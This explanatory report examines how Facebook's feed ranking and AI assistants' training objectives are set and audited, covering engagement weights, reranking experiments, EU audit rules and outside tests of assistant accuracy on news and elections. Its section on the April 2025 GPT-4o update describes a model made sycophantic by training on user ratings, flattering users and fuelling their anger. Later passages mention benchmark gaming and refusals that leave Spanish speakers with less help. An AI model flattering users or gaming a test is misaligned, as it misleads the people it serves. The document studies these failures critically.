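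Facebook treated effort as a sign of meaning when it set the weights. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that Facebook valued an emoji reaction at five likes because choosing one took an extra step and suggested that the post had made a stronger emotional impression. But an angry reaction takes the same extra step as a loving one. According to CNN Business, Facebook put together the first version of the weights in just over a month at the end of 2017, and someone at the company asked in an internal note how the team could use rigorous research to choose weights in that time. A spokeswoman replied that significant research had gone into the change and that Facebook had tested several versions before launch.

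### How publishers and parties adapted

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were the ones that spread. One of them, a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If a tenth of those comments had counted as significant, they would have earned the post 48,000 points before any multipliers, the same as 48,000 likes. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

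Facebook's data scientists cited BuzzFeed's complaint about the new ranking in a memo and agreed that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. They blamed the heavy weight given to reshared material, in which misinformation and violent content were unusually common. BuzzFeed had a reason to criticise the ranking, because its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018.

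Political parties described similar pressure. Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had moved from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative ones because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. These accounts came from several countries and reflected badly on the people who gave them, which makes them more believable, although parties may like to blame an algorithm for their own choices. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the rise followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain it without any change in ranking.

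The change largely worked for the company. Time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but tests in August 2018 showed that the decline in comments had slowed and that the number of daily users had mostly improved. There is less evidence that users benefited. One memo reported that people found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, but in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had become worse.

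### Which weights Facebook cut

Facebook's data scientists focused on a component called downstream MSI. It raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Early tests showed that reducing this component for posts about politics and health helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI to promote well-being, but was now rejecting improvements to the feed because they would lower MSI. In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political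 posts.

Facebook also reduced the weight of emoji reactions, each of which had counted as much as five likes since 2017 (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*). *How Facebook Fills the Feed* describes internal research from 2018 which found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. About two years later, Facebook cut the weight of "angry" to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two likes, according to Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'*. It did so mainly because it had evidence that users disliked seeing angry reactions on their posts. *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a short summary of Merrill and Oremus's article, adds that the cut had no effect on engagement. If so, Facebook could have made it years earlier without losing engagement.

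Penalties could also leave harmful posts ranked above ordinary ones, because a post could earn unlimited points. A 90% penalty would reduce a post with 100,000 points to 10,000, still far ahead of an ordinary post with 500.

### Posts that were "bad for the world"

Facebook also asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict their answers, and demoted posts that it predicted users would call bad. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that the first test reduced the visibility of objectionable posts but also led people to open Facebook less often. The team then tested a version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved this weaker version.

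The two tests show that the number of visits limited how much weight Facebook gave to social value. To learn this, an auditor would have needed the results for the rejected version and Facebook's rules for deciding what to launch, because the final formula does not show it.

### Re-ranking without the platform's help

Researchers outside the companies have studied rankings without such access. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about the first ten tweets in their engagement-based feeds and the first ten in their chronological feeds. Among political tweets, 62% of those in the engagement-based feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Milli and colleagues also used the answers to calculate an alternative ranking by stated preferences. No one used this ranking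 as a live feed, so the study cannot show whether it would have led people to use Twitter less.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran a preregistered experiment on live X feeds with 1,256 people over ten days of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the posts X was about to display and sent them to the researchers' server. There, a language model scored the posts for partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes, and the server returned them in a new order.

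People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party about 2.1 points higher on a 100-point scale than people in the control group. In a parallel test, people who saw more hostile posts rated the party lower by a similar amount. Together, these results are good evidence that such posts affect feelings towards opponents, at least in the short term. The ten-day tests were too short to show how ranking hostile posts lower would affect long-term use of X, because users can take about three months to adjust to a change.

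Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, run in 2020, had found no effect on polarization. Researchers working with the company replaced some users' feeds with chronological ones, removed reshares or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. The result for reshares is surprising, since Facebook's staff had blamed them for the angrier feed. Removing reshares may have had no effect because it also removed harmless ones, while Piccardi's team moved only hostile posts. Reshares could also have changed what parties published, which an experiment on individual users would miss.

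### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings for up to six months on Facebook, Reddit and X. The team selected three through a competition among researchers and added two of its own. It randomly assigned 9,386 American adults to one of the rankings or to the platforms' normal feeds. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied the rankings by reordering, removing or adding posts.

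| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered posts with insults, moral outrage and similar features | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
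| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings | −0.044 standard deviations |

The main analysis combined all five groups. Polarization, which the team measured by feelings towards the parties and comfort with having friends on the other side, fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, as they felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. In the United States, this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades, so the change would reverse about two and a half years of growth.

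The evidence for this effect is modest. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes, and the polarization result was significant at the 5% level. If a treatment does nothing and the ten outcomes are independent, at least one will reach that level in 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% of experiments. However, all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and Piccardi's experiment had already found a similar effect. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the team found no sign that the rankings affected who dropped out.

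The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. The ranking that added news reduced polarization but did not leave people better informed.

Stray and colleagues conclude that less divisive feeds need not conflict with the platforms' business. On average, the new rankings increased active use of X by about 19 seconds a day, but reduced use of Facebook by 22 seconds and of Reddit by 12. These figures cover only desktop computers, whereas most people use social media mainly on their phones. The result for X shows that a platform's existing ranking does not always maximize time spent. Facebook's own first test of demoting "bad" posts had also found a small drop in use.

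Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations on average. The fall was largest for Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064). Both added posts from accounts that people did not follow to their feeds, and may have displaced posts they valued. A platform that wanted to reduce polarization would therefore have to decide how much dissatisfaction to accept. However, the ranking that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones reduced polarization almost as much as Add News without a significant fall in user experience.

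The experiment could not test how people would change what they post, because too few users had the new rankings for those posting to notice. Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit if a whole platform adopted the rankings, since politicians and journalists would have a reason to be more constructive. The parties in Poland and Spain showed that politicians do respond to ranking. But they respond to what the software rewards, so a campaign could learn to score highly for compassion by opening every attack on its opponents with a touching personal story. A platform could test for this by introducing the ranking in a few countries first and having independent coders compare how political posts changed there and in similar countries without it.

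### What the Digital Services Act requires

Platforms have no duty to adopt any of these rankings. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) does give outsiders some means of checking the ones they use. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must:

- assess each year the risks their services create, for example to elections, fundamental rights and children, and take measures to reduce them
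- pay for an independent audit at least once a year and publish the report
- give vetted researchers data for studying these risks
- offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

The rules implementing researchers' access to platforms' non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. A platform can object to a request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative, and a national regulator decides. This access could let researchers examine internal data that a browser extension cannot collect.

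The auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty, and recommends remedies if the overall opinion is not positive. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the act against the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

### What auditors tested

*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, by the accounting firm BDO, covers August 2024 to June 2025. BDO checked that X's terms of service linked to a plain-language explanation of its recommenders, and that the explanation gave the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. It confirmed on X's home page that users could switch between the "For You" and "Following" tabs. It also inspected material on whether each recommender had an option without profiling. BDO reached a positive conclusion on all of these points.

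None of the tests that BDO describes for these duties measured which posts the ranking promoted. The study that used AI agents to compare X's algorithmic and chronological feeds found large differences in political content. BDO could approve the explanation and the tabs without considering such differences, because these duties concern disclosure and choice.

Audits the year before had varied in depth. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audit reports on four platforms. YouTube's auditors looked at recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings had an influence, but did not say how much. For Facebook and Instagram, auditors confirmed that the option existed and was easy to find. A different firm, BDO, used almost word for word the same sentence about this feature on X. KPMG, which audited TikTok, said it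 lacked the evidence to determine whether the settings had changed recommendations properly throughout the period.

Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok got a worse result because its auditor admitted this limit, while other platforms received positive conclusions based on weak evidence. If that continues, platforms will have a reason to prefer auditors who ask for less evidence. Solarova and colleagues also cite research that shows why auditors should not rely on a platform's own explanations. TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

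Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated users and record what the system recommends to them. To test the option without profiling, an auditor could open two accounts, watch football on one and cookery on the other, then switch off profiling on both. If the overlap between their recommendations rose from 10% before the switch to 90% afterwards, the option would be largely working as promised. If the overlap stayed at 10%, the auditor would have good reason to suspect that the accounts' histories still affected the recommendations.

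### Where auditors gave no opinion

BDO reached no opinion on ten of X's 75 auditable duties because the Commission was investigating them. The most important gap was the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the ten also included the duty to give researchers access to public data. BDO argued that it could not design adequate tests without knowing the Commission's reasons or criteria. For 14 other duties, including access for vetted researchers, BDO examined only X's procedures because nothing it could test had happened during the period.

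Auditors can still give opinions on matters that are under investigation. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X's previous auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on risk duties that were already under investigation. X then replaced FTI with BDO, while the other companies in the comparison kept their auditors. This does not prove that X was punishing FTI, but the suspicion is hard to dismiss because platforms choose and pay their auditors.

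KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) shows how common these results were across 23 services. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in how the audit system is perceived, but readers can check its figures against the published reports.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the main ranking parameters | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
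| Offer an option without profiling | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Give researchers access to public data | 67% | 10% | 0% | 24% |

In the previous year, between 13% and 25% of conclusions on the recommender duties had been negative. The improvement may be real, but many platforms still did not explain clearly how much weight each parameter had. A platform's description could therefore list a parameter whose weight was too small to change the ranking, like long-term value in the earlier example of a news site, and users would not know.

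The missing conclusions on risk matter more than their number suggests because they mainly concerned large social media platforms. The auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram. The public therefore got the least assurance about the services whose rankings had caused the most concern. The Commission's investigations may eventually provide that assurance, but they take years, while the audits are supposed to be annual.

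### Risk rules and the engagement objective

In February 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that features of TikTok such as infinite scrolling were addictive and broke the law. A TikTok spokesperson called this "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July, the Commission objected to similar features of Facebook and Instagram (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026).

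On 6 November 2026 the European Commission went further and criticised TikTok's recommender itself. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains that the more users interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more such videos the system recommends. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that officials described this as EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok had identified some of the risks in its own assessments, but the Commission's investigators found that the company had not analysed them properly or introduced adequate safeguards. The finding is preliminary, and TikTok can still contest it.

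Even if the Commission wins, TikTok will not have to choose a public objective. The act sets a constraint, requiring platforms to keep certain harms under control but letting them maximize whatever they like. TikTok could limit runs of videos about sadness and continue to rank everything else by predicted viewing time. A perfect audit report would still not show whether the feed helped people understand an election, because the act does not require it to.

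This restraint makes sense because reasonable people disagree about what a feed should promote, and a government that set the objective for a platform with hundreds of millions of users could favour its own views. A rule against specific harms gives a government less room to do this than a duty to promote good content would, although regulators still have to decide what counts as a harm.

### A right to constructive optimization

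Naudts, Helberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Right to Constructive Optimization*, argue that people have a legitimate claim, as consumers and as democratic citizens, to have very large platforms respect their interests when deciding what to optimize. The claim covers platforms' content policies as well as their recommenders. They argue that the law should protect more than users' ability to read about a ranking or switch it off. Helberger's work on theories of democracy also underlies the RADio measures of normative diversity.

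The proposal addresses a real imbalance. Facebook tested a fairer feed and rejected it because it reduced visits, and users could not see this and had no say in the decision. Letting them choose between a personalized feed and a chronological one would not have helped, because neither was the feed Facebook had rejected. Citizens who don't use Facebook also had an interest in the result, since the ranking affected how parties campaigned.

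The difficulty is deciding which interests count. People may want a pleasant feed as consumers but benefit as citizens from news they would rather avoid. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding news reduced polarization but made the experience worse, and a right to have one's interests respected does not determine which effect should count for more. The theories of democracy behind RADio would also lead to different answers. If courts or regulators settled such questions in detail, they would gain much of the power over public debate that the proposal is meant to take from the platforms.

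A narrower version of the law could regulate how platforms make decisions about their feeds. It could require each platform to state what its feed is for, publish the measures it uses to approve changes, and disclose tests in which a change improved the feed by those measures but was rejected because it reduced engagement. Facebook would then have had to report both its demotion of posts that were "bad for the world" and the fall in visits that led it to choose a weaker version. Regulators would not have to say which posts were good, and auditors could examine a platform's decisions as well as its settings menu. But a platform could state a modest purpose that its existing feed already served, so the rule would work only if users, researchers or regulators could also challenge the stated purpose.

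## AI assistants: written objectives, user ratings and outside tests of answers

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, already publish something close to such a statement of purpose. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. Each describes at length how the company's models should behave, including on flattery and politics. But developers also train models on other signals, such as users' ratings of answers, and those signals can make a model behave differently from what the published text describes.

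### Measures for a single answer

An assistant writes a new answer to each request instead of choosing among existing items, as a recommender does. Coverage therefore does not apply to assistants, because there is no catalogue to divide by. List diversity does not apply either, because the user receives one answer instead of ten items that software can compare.

Both measures can also apply to the sources an assistant cites when it searches the web. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers about American elections, with about ten citations each. Local and regional news outlets received 17% of the citations, national outlets 10.8% and campaign websites 4.6%. An auditor could treat these citations as a recommended list and calculate how many outlets ever appear in it, or what share of citations goes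 to the most popular few. However, a citation doesn't prove that the answer relied on the source or that the user opened it.

Value labels carry over easily to assistants, because raters can score an answer against written criteria as they score a news item. Language models can also do the scoring, as they do for articles in the European broadcasters' news exchange. Delayed surveys may be even more useful for assistants than for recommenders. A tenant who gets a confident answer about a deposit may rate it highly at once and find out a month later that it was wrong.

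Sampled audits can also be used on assistants, but the auditor has to sample questions instead of programmes. BBC editors could list the difficult items in a catalogue they knew, but nobody can list everything people will ask an assistant. An assistant may also give different answers to the same question. If it gives the wrong registration deadline one time in five, an auditor who asks once has an 80% chance of missing the fault. Asking ten times reduces that chance to about 11%.

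### The April 2025 sycophancy incident

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used by default. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, OpenAI adjusts the model to score higher on several reward signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets, as in a recommender's weighted sum.

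The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI later concluded that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Changes to the reward that are harmless individually can together make training favour flattery. For example, if a candid answer earns 0.3 points more total reward than a flattering one, and two changes each add 0.2 points to flattering answers, either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.1 points. Both changes together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1.

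OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on prepared tasks, such as maths, coding and chat | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Staff's impressions after long conversations with the model | Some testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | No test of sycophancy |
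| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B test was a poor check because it partly used the same proxy as the training. A model that has learned to get more thumbs-ups will probably get more of them in a test, whether or not its advice has improved. The testers' impressions were more independent, but OpenAI decided that the positive results from users outweighed them, a decision it later called "the wrong call". At the BBC, by contrast, a recommender could not go live unless it satisfied the editors, however many clicks it might have attracted.

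*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI might have exposed the problem by asking a random sample of users, a week after they received advice, whether it had helped them. Some people would still be pleased with bad advice after a week, but the survey would not have simply repeated the measure used in training.

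By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised the fault. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to:

- test for sycophancy before each release
- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B tests look good
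- give more weight to staff who test the model by talking to it
- sometimes let volunteers try a version early and comment on it
- announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations.

Outsiders can check the last promise by reading the release notes. They cannot check whether OpenAI has blocked a release unless it discloses this, so a log of rejected versions and the reasons for rejecting them would help. OpenAI was still much more open than Facebook, whose tests of "bad for the world" posts became public through journalists. OpenAI published its detailed account eight days after the release began. But the account omits the weight given to the thumbs signal, the size of the A/B test and how much more sycophantic the model had become.

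### What the companies' documents promise

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) had announced a major revision of the document in February, along with early results on how well the company's models followed it. The update, released about ten weeks later, plainly did not follow it. A written objective therefore gives outsiders a standard to judge a model by, but does not ensure that training optimizes for that objective.

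The two companies' commitments are similar on most points apart from advertising, which they deal with mainly in separate announcements.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement and wellbeing | The assistant should not flatter users, and should support their relationships with other people | Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user is |
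| Political balance | The assistant should describe significant views fairly and have no agenda of its own | People across the political spectrum should be able to see Claude as fair |
| Advertising | Began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, and said they would not influence answers | Said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of adverts |
| Who decides on changes | OpenAI | Anthropic |

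Both sets of commitments reject engagement as an end in itself, whereas most commercial recommenders do not. But like the values in a broadcaster's remit, these commitments are not quantities, so someone has to decide, for example, when frequent use is a sign of dependence rather than help. A student who asks for help every evening before an exam and a lonely person who talks to the assistant instead of friends may look the same in the usage data.

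Political fairness could mean giving each party equal space or space in proportion to its support, the same ambiguity found in the RADio measures of a news feed. An auditor can still test for some kinds of unequal treatment by making paired requests. If an assistant writes a 600-word speech for one party's tax plan and a 200-word speech with three warnings for the other's, it has treated them differently by either standard. This test works less well when the evidence strongly favours one side, because good answers should then differ too.

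Even if advertising never changes an answer directly, it gives managers a reason to approve changes that lengthen conversations, because a company that sells adverts earns more when people spend longer with the assistant. Subscriptions can also reward heavy use, but less strongly when customers pay a fixed price. To test whether adverts affect answers, researchers could record how often an assistant recommends a company's products before and after that company starts to advertise, and compare the change with that for similar companies that don't advertise.

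OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a public framework and says the company wants more people to help shape AI. But OpenAI makes the final decision on the Spec's contents, as Anthropic does for its constitution. The BBC cannot rewrite its charter, and ZDF's remit changes only when the German states agree, whereas an AI company can revise its own standard before an audit or after a bad result. An auditor should therefore record which version applied on the day of the test.

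### Does training on a document change behaviour?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments on older Claude models, which tested whether written principles can influence a model beyond the situations covered in training. Anthropic trained one model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The model's rate of misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test in which it faced fictional dilemmas itself, although advising someone is a very different task from acting. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

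When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score on that test improved but its results on separate audits did not, as Goodhart's law predicts. If a developer trains on examples from a public benchmark, a better score may be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Auditors therefore need to keep some of their questions secret and replace them regularly.

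Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was more cautious in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training methods carry over to new situations, since Lindsey described how such efforts often turn out, not how they always do.

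Both accounts come from the company that writes the constitution and sells the model. They draw on access that outsiders lack, and Lindsey's conclusion is not flattering, but neither account measures how often Claude follows the constitution in ordinary use. To measure that, independent raters would need to judge a random sample of real conversations, used with permission, against the constitution. The outside tests published so far start from the narrower question of whether the assistants get the facts right.

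### The broadcasters' test of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), led by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is one of the largest tests of AI assistants' answers about news. Twenty-two public service broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, examined ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The BBC had published its own test of the same four assistants in February 2025.

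The organisers chose 30 questions that audiences had typed into search engines, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" They favoured questions that most of the broadcasters had covered. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put every question to the free version of each assistant and asked it to use that broadcaster's journalism where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites removed the blocks for the test.

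In total, 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They used five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations
- sourcing, or whether the cited sources supported the claims
- the distinction between opinion and fact
- editorialising, or adding a point of view that the broadcaster had not expressed
- context, or whether a non-expert would get a complete and fair picture.

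For each criterion, a journalist recorded no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The study found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and a problem of some kind in 81%.

The standard formula for the margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the share and n is the number of answers. With p = 0.45 and n = 2,709, it gives 1.9 percentage points. But the formula assumes 2,709 independent answers, and these came from only 30 questions, each of which produced about 90 answers. Some questions were much harder than others. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. If differences between questions account for even 5% of the variation in the ratings,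 the margin grows to about 4.4 points. No such margin covers news questions in general, because the organisers did not draw the 30 at random.

The results also differ widely between the criteria, which the overall figure does not show. The next table gives the share of each assistant's answers with a significant issue, partly calculated from the EBU's published counts.

| Assistant | Any criterion | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
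|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result, mostly because of sourcing problems, including answers that gave no direct source. It also had the fewest answers with significant factual errors, so a reader who wants correct facts would rank the assistants differently from one who wants to check where the facts came from. But about a fifth of Gemini's answers that contained quotations had a significant problem with them, so it was not clearly the most accurate assistant.

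One answer shows why sourcing matters. When asked in French whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as fact. It linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. Anyone who trusted the answer might have blamed Radio France for the error.

In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first study to 37% in the second. Some of this improvement may come from easier questions. The organisers had to choose questions further in advance for the second study, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, on which assistants tend to do badly. The assistants also refused only 0.5% of questions, compared with 3% in the first study. The extra answers help users if they are correct, but a confident mistake can do more harm than a refusal.

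### The broadcasters' stake in the result

The broadcasters that ran the test compete with AI assistants for people's attention. The EBU report warns that assistants may divert readers from publishers' websites. It calls for more control over how AI companies use broadcasters' work, more prominent links, and regulatory attention to how easily people can find public service content. At a side event of a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026, the EBU said AI companies should be held accountable for the accuracy of the news their systems generate, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

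The findings can still be right despite this interest. Anyone can follow a link and see whether it supports a claim, and journalists are well placed to notice when an assistant distorts their own reports. The organisers hid the assistants' names, gave the raters written definitions and examples, and had staff check every significant issue for evidence. The interest matters more for context and tone, where the ratings depend on editorial judgement. Journalists can reasonably disagree, for instance, about how much background an assistant should give when asked whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator.

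Even with the names hidden, the raters knew that software had written every answer. The study could have mixed in some short answers by journalists, in the same format, without telling the raters which were which. A 10% rate of significant issues in the journalists' answers would show that the assistants did much worse than professionals, while a 35% rate would suggest that the criteria were very strict. People with no connection to the broadcasters could also have re-rated a random sample.

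The test is also old now. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o at the time, about a month after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update, and OpenAI has since replaced that model. The EBU itself concluded that such tests need to become quicker and more regular.

### Tests before the 2026 American elections

Several organisations tested assistants before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study by Forum AI. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* examined answers about voting rules. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) assessed answers in English and Spanish for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. Gardner describes the largest collection of answers, which the consultancy Dewey Digital gathered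 for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good.

| Test | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | More than 3,100 questions on many news topics; four chatbots | Nearly 36% of election answers had a factual error |
| States United Democracy Center | Nearly 1,000 answers | Fewer than half pointed voters to their state's official election website |
| ISD | 2,400 answers, 400 from each model; ten states | 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% could mislead |
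| Innovating for the Public Good | An October sample of answers; seven services | 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could mislead |

These figures do not show whether assistants got better or worse during the year, because each study counted different things. For example, ISD's 29% includes answers that leave out a deadline, which would not count as a stated error in the 13.9%. Combining more criteria also raises the failure rate, because an answer can fail on any one of them. In Forum AI's study, nearly 36% of election answers had a factual error, but 90% failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection".

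Innovating for the Public Good used the exact wording of common election searches from Google's suggestions. The searches covered every candidate in 63 close races for Congress and state governor. Gardner explains that an error about voting counted as misleading if it could make someone miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. This is a good criterion because it concerns how the error could affect the voter.

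According to Gardner, about a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The typical voter's risk of getting such an answer therefore depends on which service they use, and the average of 13.9% does not describe it.

Gardner's announcement gives the number of answers collected since the project began, but not the size of the October sample or who judged it. Without the sample size, readers cannot calculate a margin of error. If the sample held 1,000 answers about voting, the margin for 13.9% would be about 2.1 points. Each of the seven services would have about 143 answers, and the margin for Claude's one in three would be nearly 8 points. The gap between Claude and ChatGPT would be much too large to be due to chance, but the gap between Claude and Copilot might be due to chance.

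NPR reported in November 2026 that part of the test had used Anthropic's developer interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Anthropic said that some of Claude's election safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit answered that it had found comparable results on the ordinary website. An auditor can avoid this dispute by testing the product that voters use, although this is slower, and companies often forbid automated use of their websites. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers, but this is hard to evaluate without a new test that uses fresh questions.

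Innovating for the Public Good also has relevant interests. Some of its questions repeated attacks on Democratic candidates in ten important races, but the announcement mentions no matching attacks on Republicans, so the results on those questions cannot show whether assistants treat the parties equally. Dewey Digital also spoke of using the research to prepare for future "AI strategies", so it may benefit if campaigns decide they need help with AI answers.

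The choice of questions can make assistants look better too. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment in which NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, asked chatbots 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did "surprisingly well". A question about a false story that fact-checkers have already examined may be easier for an assistant than one about a county's deadline for postal votes, which changes from year to year and appears on few websites.

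In three states, the services refused, failed or gave no answer on 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish and 14% of the same questions asked in English. An audit that counted only wrong answers would miss this difference. A service could even improve its accuracy in such an audit by refusing difficult questions in Spanish, leaving Spanish speakers with less help.

### Who asks for voting advice

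Auditors also need to know what people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for. That is at most about 25 conversations, too few to show much about who asks or which races they ask about.

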